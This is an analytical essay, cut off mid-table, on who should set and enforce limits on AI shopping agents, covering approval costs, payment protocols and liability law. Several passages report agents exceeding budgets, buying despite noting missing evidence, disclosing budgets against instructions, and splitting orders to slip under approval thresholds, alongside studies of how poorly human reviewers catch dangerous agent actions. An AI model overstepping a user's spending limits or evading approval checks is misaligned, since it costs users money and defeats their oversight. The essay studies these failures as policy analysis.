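# Who should set and enforce limits on the autonomy of AI agents in economic settings

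## AI agents in markets and the limits placed on them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone gave it. It works in a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around the model carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, define an agent by this loop. In markets, the steps include searching shops, comparing offers, bargaining, placing orders and paying. The agent's user is the person or firm it acts for.

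AI agents are moving into ordinary commerce. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership under which OpenAI's agents could, in principle, pay at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Both households and firms will use such agents. Fortune (2026) described Mastercard's example of a coffee shop whose agent buys web and advertising services for a launch. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy extra computing services while they work.

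Autonomy is how far an agent may act without a person deciding or approving each step. An autonomy limit is any rule that reduces this freedom, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted shops or a duty to ask before paying. Those who could set or enforce these limits include the user, the company that built the agent, the shop, the card network and the state. They are often in different countries and have different interests.

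### One purchase and the parties to it

Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy airline tickets. The parent is the user, who instructs the agent and supplies a card. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product (sometimes these are two companies). The platform is the marketplace, shop, bank or broker on whose systems the agent acts, here perhaps a travel-booking site. A platform can refuse agents altogether, as some retailers and service providers do (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The merchant is the airline, which states the price and terms and flies the passengers.

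"Payment provider" covers several firms. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Google's technical standard for purchases by agents, distinguishes the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details and releases a credential for the purchase, from the processor, which handles the payment for the merchant. The card network and the bank that issued the card are also involved. The regulator takes no part in individual purchases but writes rules that bind the other parties.

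Under AP2, the merchant verifies that the agent has approval to buy these particular items, the credential provider verifies that the agent may use this card, and the processor verifies that the credential fits this checkout. One check can pass while another fails. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a buyer who has validly authorised a spending limit but whose cart is invalid, and a genuine payment credential that does not work for the given merchant, amount or time.

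A purchase can also pass every check and still be wrong. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and imagines an agent told to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

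The holiday involves three kinds of failure, though Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, treats them as one, an error of judgment inside a valid authorisation. The wrong weekend is a mistake about a fact the parent knew and could have stated exactly. The distant hotel goes against a preference the parent may never have put into words. The bags are missing because another firm's software out-negotiated the family's. A rule that prevents one of these errors may not prevent the others. The differences also affect what can be proved afterwards. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that proving an agent did what it owed its user depends partly on what the merchant published before the sale. If the hotel's page never gave the distance to the beach, the parent will struggle to show that the agent overlooked it.

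### Capability, authority and autonomy

The holiday agent's capability, authority and autonomy are easy to confuse. Its capability is what it can do, in this case search, compare, fill in forms and pay. Its authority is what it is entitled to do, in this case spend up to $5,000 on travel. Its autonomy is how much it does before a person decides anything.

An AI agent may be able to take an action without being authorized to take it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that could construct a valid order to a stockbroker but has no permission to place one. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil compare an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but must still seek approval first. They grade capability and permitted autonomy on separate five-step scales,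 and an agent's capability sets the maximum autonomy it may have.

Zheng and colleagues include a table that sets a maximum grade of autonomy for each grade of capability. That cap looks too strict for commerce. A very simple program can safely reorder paper towels every month without supervision because the task is so narrow. Zheng and colleagues concede in their text that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope.

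Authority and autonomy are harder to separate, and some writers do not try. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer systems, grades autonomy by the strongest action a system performs without a new human decision, and therefore calls autonomy a property of authority. This is a sensible shortcut for an auditor, but it obscures the difference between two ways of limiting a shopping agent. An agent with $5,000 to spend that must ask before every booking has wide authority and little autonomy, while the paper-towel program has little authority and wide autonomy. Anyone who wants to limit an agent can cut its budget or require it to ask first, and these limits have different drawbacks and prevent different errors.

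### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale for purchases. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's capability. The role left to the user determines the level. The paper's running example is a research report, but the scale applies equally well to buying a holiday.

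- **Level 1, the user as operator.** The parent plans the trip and opens the airline's site. The agent compares fares or fills in a form when the parent calls on it, and takes no action without that call or an approval.
- **Level 2, the user as collaborator.** The agent drafts an itinerary and the parent edits it. They divide the work, so that the agent looks for flights while the parent picks a hotel, and the parent can take over the agent's share at any moment.
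- **Level 3, the user as consultant.** The agent plans and books most of the trip but comes back with questions of preference: a bigger room, or a shorter walk to the sea? The parent can ask for changes, but may have no means of taking the controls directly.
- **Level 4, the user as approver.** The agent chooses the flights and the hotel. It turns to the parent only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password or is about to do something consequential such as paying. The parent can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
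- **Level 5, the user as observer.** The agent books everything. The parent can read a log of what it did, and has one control, an emergency off switch.

An agent that needs approval for every purchase can still have a lot of autonomy, depending on how much it decides before the user sees anything. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, for instance, requires a security check before each payment, but an agent that plans a whole trip and stops only for that check is at level 4 on this scale, one step from the top. Wagman is therefore too quick to dismiss an agent that needs such approval as "a faster checkout button, not an agent". *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which tests when shopping agents go ahead and buy, divides the process into five steps: recommending, shortlisting, filling a cart, checkout and purchase. If approval is required only at the last step, the user can accept or refuse one itinerary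 but doesn't see the flights and hotels the agent rejected.

It is hard to determine an agent's level of autonomy from tests. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures. Feng and colleagues object to this and propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a task alone and a user then gives increasing help until it succeeds. But their procedure would assign level 5 to any agent that succeeds alone, even one built to ask before every payment. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability. For purchases, it is safer to judge autonomy by where the agent must stop.

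### What a limit can restrict

Most autonomy limits in use or proposed fall into eight kinds, based on what they restrict. For each kind, the table gives a rule the parent might have set and the effect that rule would have had on the three errors.

| What the limit restricts | A rule for the holiday | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Spend no more than $5,000 | None of the errors, since every booking fits the budget |
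| Counterparty | Buy only from listed airlines and hotels | Nothing, if this airline and this hotel are on the list |
| Type of action | Book only for stated dates; buy nothing nonrefundable; accept no altered terms | The wrong weekend and the missing bags |
| Duration | The permission to buy ends on Friday night | None of the errors; it blocks charges after Friday |
| Speed | Make one booking a day | Nothing alone, but the parent has a day to spot the flight dates before the agent books the hotel |
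| Approval steps | Ask before each payment | Whatever the screen shows and the parent reads: probably the dates, perhaps the bags |
| Delegation | Hand no work to other agents, or only within the same budget | None of the errors, unless another agent made them |
| Ability to be stopped | One control halts the agent and cancels open orders | Bookings still to come, but not the money spent on the flights |

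The rules that a computer can check most easily, on amount, counterparty and duration, catch nothing here, but they are still useful. A $5,000 cap limits the loss from every error, including errors nobody thought of, even though it doesn't prevent them. An expiry date similarly limits how long the exposure lasts. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

Rules on the type of action work far better, provided that someone writes them correctly. Wagman complains that permissions today centre on price limits, timing and product parameters, and wants them to record the user's priorities as well. For the weekend, though, a parameter requiring the outbound flight to leave on a named date is enough. But when the user will be absent at the moment of purchase, AP2 has the shopping agent itself draft the constraints. The user then approves them on a trusted screen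 as part of a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may do. If the agent has misread "the long weekend" and the parent misses the mistake, the limit will contain the wrong date, and every later check will confirm that the agent complied.

Wagman's suggestion, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", combines a restriction on the type of action with an approval step. The agent could still have chosen the wrong weekend, but the family would have had refundable tickets or been asked before the agent bought nonrefundable ones. Approval only helps if the person giving it pays attention, and Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4.

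Delegation needs its own limit because an agent can pass work to other agents. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' spending, a hotel-booking agent hired by the holiday agent does not get another $5,000. The protocol debits a sub-agent's spending from its parent agent's budget, gives it only a subset of the parent's powers, and limits the chain to five agents deep. Requests for review always go to the human at the top, so one agent cannot approve another's purchase. These rules keep the accounting correct, but they do not ensure that the instruction "near the beach" reaches the agent that books the hotel. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents.

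The hotel error is hard to prevent with fixed rules. The parent could have required a hotel within a ten-minute walk of the sea, and that rule would have worked. But the parent might also have cared about noise, stairs, a kitchen or a cot, and nobody lists all of these in advance. A level 3 agent that asks about preferences is more likely to avoid such errors than any fixed rule.

### Setting a limit, enforcing it and bearing the loss

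Someone who "controls" an agent's spending may have any of three separate roles: they chose the limit, they can stop a purchase that breaks it, or they pay when the purchase goes through anyway.

In the partnership between Visa and OpenAI, setting a limit, enforcing it and bearing the loss when it fails can fall to three different parties. The user sets spending caps, approval thresholds and restrictions on merchants, as The Next Web described the plan. Visa supplies card credentials tied to a specific agent and authorises payments in real time, so it can refuse a charge. If a thief takes over the agent and orders from a shop the user had excluded, and the payment goes through, the merchant often bears the loss under ordinary card rules for online fraud. Banks are not sure those rules will apply to agents. Quartz (2026) reported that they worry especially about who would be responsible for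 fraud when an agent uses a cardholder's account.

Setting a limit is easier than enforcing it. A parent can tell an agent "never buy nonrefundable tickets", and the agent may well comply, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* warns that such instructions steer behaviour without creating an enforceable boundary. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, make the same distinction. They compare training an agent to follow instructions to training drivers, and systems outside the agent to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on good and bad drivers alike. AP2 goes furthest in this direction. It treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the checks to run in deterministic code, which no language model can override with persuasive text.

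An enforceable limit can still fail if the agent doesn't apply it. Suppose the parent cuts the holiday budget from $5,000 to $4,000 after the agent has started work, and the agent, which never rechecks the figure, spends the full $5,000. The parent complains to the travel-booking site, which has a dispute process. The parent set the limit, the agent's software failed to apply it, and the site decides who pays.

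Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so liability, the legal duty to bear a loss after it has happened, must fall on a person or company. For failures like the holiday example, Wagman lists five candidates: the user whose instruction was unclear, the company behind the model that misunderstood it, the merchant whose agent bargained the terms down, the platform that ranked the offers, and the firm that processed the payment. No current rule determines which of them is liable.

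Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes tying liability to control of the agent. Liability rests largely with the user while the user closely oversees the agent, and moves towards the developer as the agent's autonomy rises. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars, which shields the person in the car when the vehicle drives itself. Under that law, an insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The principle suits the wrong-weekend case, which is between the parent and the company whose agent misread the dates. It suits the missing-bags case less well, because Interface divides the responsible actors into developers and users, and the airline, which gained from that error, is neither.

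Who bears the losses also affects who has a reason to enforce limits. Wagman recalls that when the card industry introduced chip cards, it made the party that had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade. An airline that had to refund the bags would have a similar reason to check what its agent was removing from the family's booking.

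## What limits cost and what they prevent

Every limit on an agent has drawbacks. A spending cap can block a purchase the user wanted. An approval step takes the user's time, and a cheap fare may sell out while the agent waits. A limit is worth having only if it prevents losses larger than those it causes. The approval step is the easiest limit to analyse this way, because a few numbers determine whether the agent should ask.

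### When it pays to ask

Suppose an agent is about to buy something. Let p be the chance that the purchase is wrong and L the loss if it is. Without an approval step, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user catches a wrong purchase with probability q, so the expected loss falls to (1 − q) × p × L. But reviewing the purchase costs the user some time and attention, c, and waiting has a cost of its own, d. Asking therefore pays when the loss it prevents is larger than what it costs:

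q × p × L > c + d

Dividing both sides by q × p gives the smallest loss worth asking about, (c + d) / (q × p). The table shows this threshold for illustrative values of q and p, with c + d fixed at $2.

| Situation | p | q | Share of the loss the user bears | Asking pays the user when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user | 5% | 80% | All | $50 |
| User worn down by repeated prompts | 5% | 10% | All | $400 |
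| More reliable agent | 1% | 80% | All | $250 |
| Other people bear most of the loss | 5% | 80% | A quarter | $200 |
| Worn-down user, and others bear most of the loss | 5% | 10% | A quarter | $1,600 |

L is the loss from a mistake, which can be far smaller than the price. If a $600 hotel booking is refundable, the user only has to cancel it if it's wrong, so the agent can reasonably book it without asking. A nonrefundable $60 ticket, however, is over the attentive user's threshold.

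The fourth row shows why it can be efficient for someone other than the user to set some limits. In this example, a thief could take over the agent and order goods, and the merchant and the bank would bear three quarters of the loss. With $100 at stake, a prompt is worth having because it prevents $4 of expected loss and costs $2 in time and delay. But the user bears the whole $2 and saves only $1 of the $4, so a sensible user turns the prompt off. The same is true of any purchase with between $50 and $200 at stake.

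The merchant or the bank would not necessarily choose better. If a bank bears three quarters of the loss and none of the $2 cost of asking, it gains from a prompt on every purchase, even a $5 one. Its limit would be too strict, while the user's would be too loose. Only someone who bears the whole loss and the whole cost of asking would prefer the $50 threshold, which is one reason liability matters when choosing who sets limits.

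### How often agents get purchases wrong

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which shopping agents exceeded the user's budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. The study appears to be *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), whose full results are less alarming.

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products in electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could and reject any deal above its budget. They tested five budgets for each product, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the seller would lose money on any price the buyer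 could accept, so the right outcome was no deal.

Six of the nine models went over budget at rates between 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) and 2.98% (o4-mini). The other three, which were older or smaller, had rates of 4.78% (Qwen2.5-14B), 6.25% (GPT-3.5) and 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B). No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so these averages understate the risk to people on tight budgets.

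An overrun of this kind is a poor reason to require approval, because a payment system that refuses any charge above the budget would have stopped every one of these purchases without anyone's approval. Approval steps are better kept for errors that a computer cannot detect so easily.

Zhu and colleagues also found errors that a cap does not prevent and may encourage. Several models paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary. Agents also bargained less as their budgets grew, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A user who sets a generous cap for safety may therefore pay more. One remedy is to set the cap in the payment system and give the agent a lower target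 price, though an agent that doesn't know the real budget may turn down deals the user would have accepted.

Agents fail far more often in 2026 tests of harder shopping tasks. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents must use coupons to fill a basket within a budget. The best of 22 configurations succeeded on 61.2% of the tasks. In *Shopping Companion* (2026), an agent must recall a shopper's preferences from earlier conversations and find matching products. GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded 64.5% of the time, and most of its failures came from checking too little or making other errors with its tools.

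These results show that p depends heavily on the task, but they don't establish that p is nearly 40%. A missed coupon counts as a failure but may cost the user only a dollar, benchmark designers choose hard tasks, and newer models will probably do better than GPT-5. The value of p also depends on the model. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where one seller negotiates with several buyers at once, Llama-3.3-70B violated its constraints, chiefly by selling below cost, at a rate of 35.9%. The sellers in the study by Zhu and colleagues, who faced one buyer at a time, did so at rates between 0.31% and 7.91%. A regulator who set one approval threshold for all agents would have to assume a single value of p, which could not fit this range.

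*Preference Is Not Permission* addresses more directly when an agent should ask. The researchers start with a case where everything favours buying: the product fits, the evidence is complete, the shop accepts returns and the price is normal. Then they change one circumstance at a time. Fifteen people role-played the user and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. "Confirm first" was the most common answer. Sixteen models, facing the same choices, went further than these people would have allowed. Some bought even when their own notes recorded that the necessary evidence was missing.

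When the only change was that the seller had no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead, two Gemini 2.5 models did so about a quarter of the time, and the models that went ahead most often did so in at least 93% of cases. The instructions encouraged the agent to go ahead by saying that the user did not want to be contacted unless necessary and that stopping at a recommendation left the job unfinished. But real users will give similar instructions, since avoiding interruptions is much of the reason to have an agent.

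The circumstances in this test correspond to terms in the approval model. Missing evidence raises p, and a final sale raises L. A fast-selling item raises d, which is a reason not to wait. But the people in the study became more cautious when an item was scarce and the evidence was weak. They may have taken "only two left" as a sales tactic, in which case scarcity also raises p.

### How much a reviewer catches

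The best evidence on q comes from programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code that for a long time asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

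If p is 5% and asking costs $2, the threshold is about $235 when q is 17% and $800 when q is 5%. The illustrative q of 80% in the table above looks very optimistic for a user who sees many prompts.

Shoppers might do better than the testers, because their own money is at stake. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command threatened nothing of theirs. A line like "$480, nonrefundable, 14 June" is also easier to read than a line of code. However, the commands in Anthropic's study were visibly dangerous, while the error in a purchase may not appear on the screen at all. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing a product that replaces most approvals with an automated check.

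That check, a separate classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. It missed 116, and people stopped only six of those, so adding a human reviewer after it would have caught about 5% of the commands it missed. This is strong evidence for placing an automated check before the human one, at least where danger is visible in the action itself. The evidence is weaker for shopping, because a classifier cannot recognise an unsuitable hotel without knowing what the user wants.

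Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, people seem to engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones. Some of the rejections will have been changes of mind, so 39% isn't an estimate of q, but it suggests that a parent would look more carefully at a whole itinerary than at six separate payment requests.

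Users also remove approval steps more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

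I would be a mistake to carry that conclusion over to purchases without adjustment.

Watching an agent works when the user has time to intervene and the damage can be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, about half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a shopping agent can buy a nonrefundable ticket before a user who is watching notices the mistake. Relying on the user to interrupt a shopping agent therefore works only if something else, such as a refund period or a delay before the charge, gives the user time to act.

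Programming also gives a rough idea of how much approvals slow work. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted the automated check completed about 25% more proposed code changes. The customers chose to adopt it, so some of the difference may be due to who adopted it. No comparable figure exists for shopping, where a person may lose very little by confirming a purchase an hour later.

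### What delegation gains and loses in a market

Approval steps also affect how well a market of agents works. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants, question the restaurants' agents, and order and pay without human approval. A customer gains the value of a suitable meal minus its price. An order missing even one required dish or amenity is worth nothing, so the customer loses the whole price.

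When the market gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse with an ordinary search tool, but the leading models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. Agents gained by asking about things the menu did not list.

When the number of search results shown to AI agents rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

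Limiting these agents to a short list of suitable sellers might have helped them, although it could only harm a perfect shopper by removing options. Requiring them to collect three offers before paying might also have helped. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rule, but it addresses the bias they found and would add only the time needed for two more replies. The benefit of a short list depends on who writes it, however, because a marketplace that sells places on the list has reasons besides suitability for choosing sellers.

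The restaurants and customers in that market were synthetic, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated for them, and no human approved any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

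The average deal was worth about $22. If asking costs each party $2, as in the illustrative model, requiring approval from both buyer and seller would have cost $744, or nearly a fifth of the value traded. Approval would have stopped the snowboard purchase, because the owner would have recognised the snowboard at once. But with p at 5% and q at 80%, a prompt on a $22 deal saves at most 88 cents, less than the $2 it costs. If these numbers are roughly right and colleagues rarely cheat one another, the employees were right to do without prompts.

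Approval would have done little about the experiment's more important problem, which was that participants with a weaker model got worse deals. In two parallel runs of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some participants Claude Haiku 4.5 and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

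So q depends on the kind of error. A person can spot a duplicate snowboard but can't tell that a better agent would have sold the bike for $27 more. A screen that displays "Sell for $38?" takes the user's time and catches almost nothing, unless it also shows what similar bikes have sold for. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices either, once it accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

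Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap, and it was larger for sellers. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak agents paid up to 2% more when buying and earned 7% to 14% less when selling. These losses come from unequal skill, and restricting the agent's autonomy does not remove them. Neither this study nor the two market experiments compared agents with people bargaining for themselves, so none of them measures how much a user gives up by refusing to delegate.

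### Stopping every purchase or only the unusual ones

Some limits, such as a rule that the agent must ask before each payment, delay every action. Others take effect only when something unusual happens, such as a charge above a certain amount or a payment to a new seller. Trading halts work this way, stopping a market only after an extreme price movement.

In a hypothetical household, an agent makes 100 purchases a month, with $20 at stake in each of 90 and $500 at stake in each of the other ten. As before, p is 5% and each prompt costs $2.

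| Rule | Prompts | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time, and the user stays attentive (q = 80%) | 100 | $272 | $200 | $72 |
| Ask every time, and the user stops reading (q = 10%) | 100 | $34 | $200 | −$166 |
| Ask only about the ten large purchases (q = 80%) | 10 | $200 | $20 | $180 |

Asking the user about every purchase is worse than asking only about the ten large ones, even if the user never tires of prompts, because the small purchases aren't worth asking about. If the user does tire, the unnecessary prompts also make the useful ones less effective. Asking only about the large purchases works so well because they contain 74% of the money at risk.

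The advantage shrinks when purchases are alike. If the agent makes a hundred purchases with $60 at stake in each, an attentive user gains 40 cents from each prompt, and a tired one loses $1.70. Grouping the purchases would be better. With one request for every ten purchases, the user reviews $600 at a time, and the evidence from Claude Code suggests that people examine a whole plan more carefully than its separate steps.

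An agent can also get around a threshold for single purchases by splitting a large order into smaller ones. If it needs approval above $50, it can make ten purchases of $49, either because a thief controls it or because it has found that small orders go through faster. A limit on total spending over a day or a week prevents most of this, but the agent can still spend the whole allowance in a few minutes unless there is also a limit on how fast it can spend.

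*AESP*, the proposed protocol for agents' spending, combines several such triggers. Its software checks each payment against eight conditions, including the amount, the recipient, the time of day and the remaining budget. A payment that meets them all goes through without human involvement. Otherwise the user receives an approval request, which by default expires after 30 minutes. The design is meant to add less than 200 milliseconds to a typical transaction and to block or refer at most 5% of legitimate requests. If each review costs $2, referring 5% of legitimate purchases would cost an average of ten cents per purchase, compared with $2 for asking every time.

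These are targets, and *AESP* reports no measurements of either. Its planned test would also not measure the more important drawback of limits, which is that they block some purchases the user would want, such as an urgent repair at ten at night when the agent may pay only until nine. The 500 legitimate requests in the test all comply with the user's policy by construction, so software that applies the policy correctly should pass nearly all of them. To measure how often limits block wanted purchases, someone would have to record what real users approve when the software refers a purchase to them.

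A rule that refers only unusual purchases to the user needs a good definition of "unusual". The agent is a poor judge of this, since models in *Preference Is Not Permission* often bought after marking the evidence they needed as missing. As an alternative, the same study tested a simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's decisions about when an agent may buy. It predicted that person's other decisions with a median score of 0.79, better than any combination of prompt and AI model tested. Scores for individuals ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, so some users would still see many wrong decisions. What the model learned also did not carry over between clothing and hotels, so a user would have to answer new questions for each kind of purchase.

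## How to judge who should set a limit

The ideal limit-setter would bear the whole loss from a mistake and the whole cost of the limit, but no party to an agent's purchase does. The choice is therefore among imperfect candidates, and five questions help to compare them:

- Does the candidate know the risk?
- Does it bear enough of the loss to care?
- Can it make the limit hold?
- Can it see harms that appear only across many purchases or many agents?
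- Do the people whom the limit binds have a say in it, or a remedy when it is wrong?

Lawyers and economists have argued about knowledge, loss and control for more than fifty years, because the same questions arise in deciding who should pay for a car crash or a faulty machine.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explain the reasoning. If bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would agree beforehand that whoever could take precautions most cheaply should do so. Strangers can't make that agreement before an accident, so a court should assign the loss to the person who would have agreed to take the precaution. That person may be the injurer,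 the victim or a third party.

Wagman suggests the same principle for AI agents, but the family holiday shows that one purchase can have several cheapest avoiders, one for each mistake. The developer could build a date check once and protect every customer from booking the wrong weekend. Only the parent knew how much the beach mattered, so a sentence from the parent was the easiest way to avoid the distant hotel. The airline wrote the counteroffer that removed the bags, so it could easily have flagged the change.

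Courts traditionally use a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. This test makes the same kind of comparison as the approval model and requires the judge to estimate every quantity. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) simplify the judge's task in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of their article on strict liability. The judge decides only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party pays whether or not it was careless, so it has a strong incentive to compare the costs well.

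Calabresi and Hirschoff also show that preventing accidents can cost more than necessary when courts judge the wrong party's precautions. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If a careless victim can recover nothing, the injurer can leave the precaution to the victim, who spends $45 more than the injurer would have. An airline could likewise leave precautions to families if they lost their claims by failing to read the altered terms.

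The economist Mario Rizzo rejects this approach because, as *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his argument, technology changes too unpredictably, and social cost is too hard to measure, for courts to identify the cheaper avoider. AI agents illustrate the problem well, since the cheapest protection against a wrong date might be a second look by the user this year and an automatic check next year. But a rule that doesn't try to identify the cheaper avoider still puts the loss on someone. It is better to choose that party on a reasonable guess and revise the choice later, as long as everyone knows who currently bears the loss before they trade.

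### Knowing the risk

Whoever sets a limit needs to know how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The developer of a travel-booking agent can measure how often it misreads dates, the user knows what the trip is for, and a card network sees fraud at thousands of shops. None of them has all the information required to use the approval model.

Knowledge is also a poor guide to who should set a limit when the party that has it cannot act on it. Calabresi and Hirschoff concede that the party best placed to weigh the costs is not always the one best placed to act, and that a court must then compare the candidates' relative advantages. This situation is common with AI agents. For example, a user who could tell that an agent had chosen the wrong hotel may see the choice only after the agent has paid.

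One response is to divide responsibility by type of failure. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act on other companies' platforms, would make the agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its permission or keeps acting after that permission is cancelled. The platform would be responsible for weak login security and for arbitrarily blocking compliant agents, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding warnings. This division is sensible, but it doesn't cover the airline whose agent stripped out the bags, or a hotel that satisfies every instruction and still disappoints the family.

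The law can also put the loss on the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, while the designer of the memory or retrieval software that caused the error cannot. If shoppers review purchases as poorly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment reviewed commands, making the approver pay would mostly punish people for errors they were unlikely to notice.

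### Liability or a rule set in advance

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that will pay if something goes wrong. Regulation prescribes the precaution before anything happens. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in its final form in 1984, compares them on four factors:

1. **Knowledge.** Liability works better when private parties understand the risk better than the authority does, and regulation when the authority knows more.
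2. **Ability to pay.** Liability loses force if the party that causes the harm cannot pay for all of it.
3. **The chance of escaping suit.** Liability also loses force if victims often don't sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts are expensive when a dispute arises, while a rule needs someone to write it and check compliance even if no harm ever occurs.

Shavell concludes that it is broadly sensible to do what is done in practice, which is to leave ordinary accidents mostly to liability and add regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment. Purchases by AI agents don't clearly belong in either category. Users know their own preferences better than any regulator could, which favours liability. But hardly anyone will sue over a $60 ticket, and a person whose agent bargained badly may never find out.

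Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the comparison into mathematics. A party spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If the harm is h, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. But the party has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability r. Under liability, it therefore minimises

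x + p(x) × r × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. If r is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes too little care.

### The party that cannot pay

Suppose the operator of a buying agent can spend $30 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10,000 loss from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution saves $50 in expected loss, so it is worth taking. But if the operator has only $4,000, it can lose no more than that. The precaution then saves the operator only $20, so it skips the precaution.

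| Operator's assets | Chance of suit | Damages if sued | Saving to the operator | Spends the $30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
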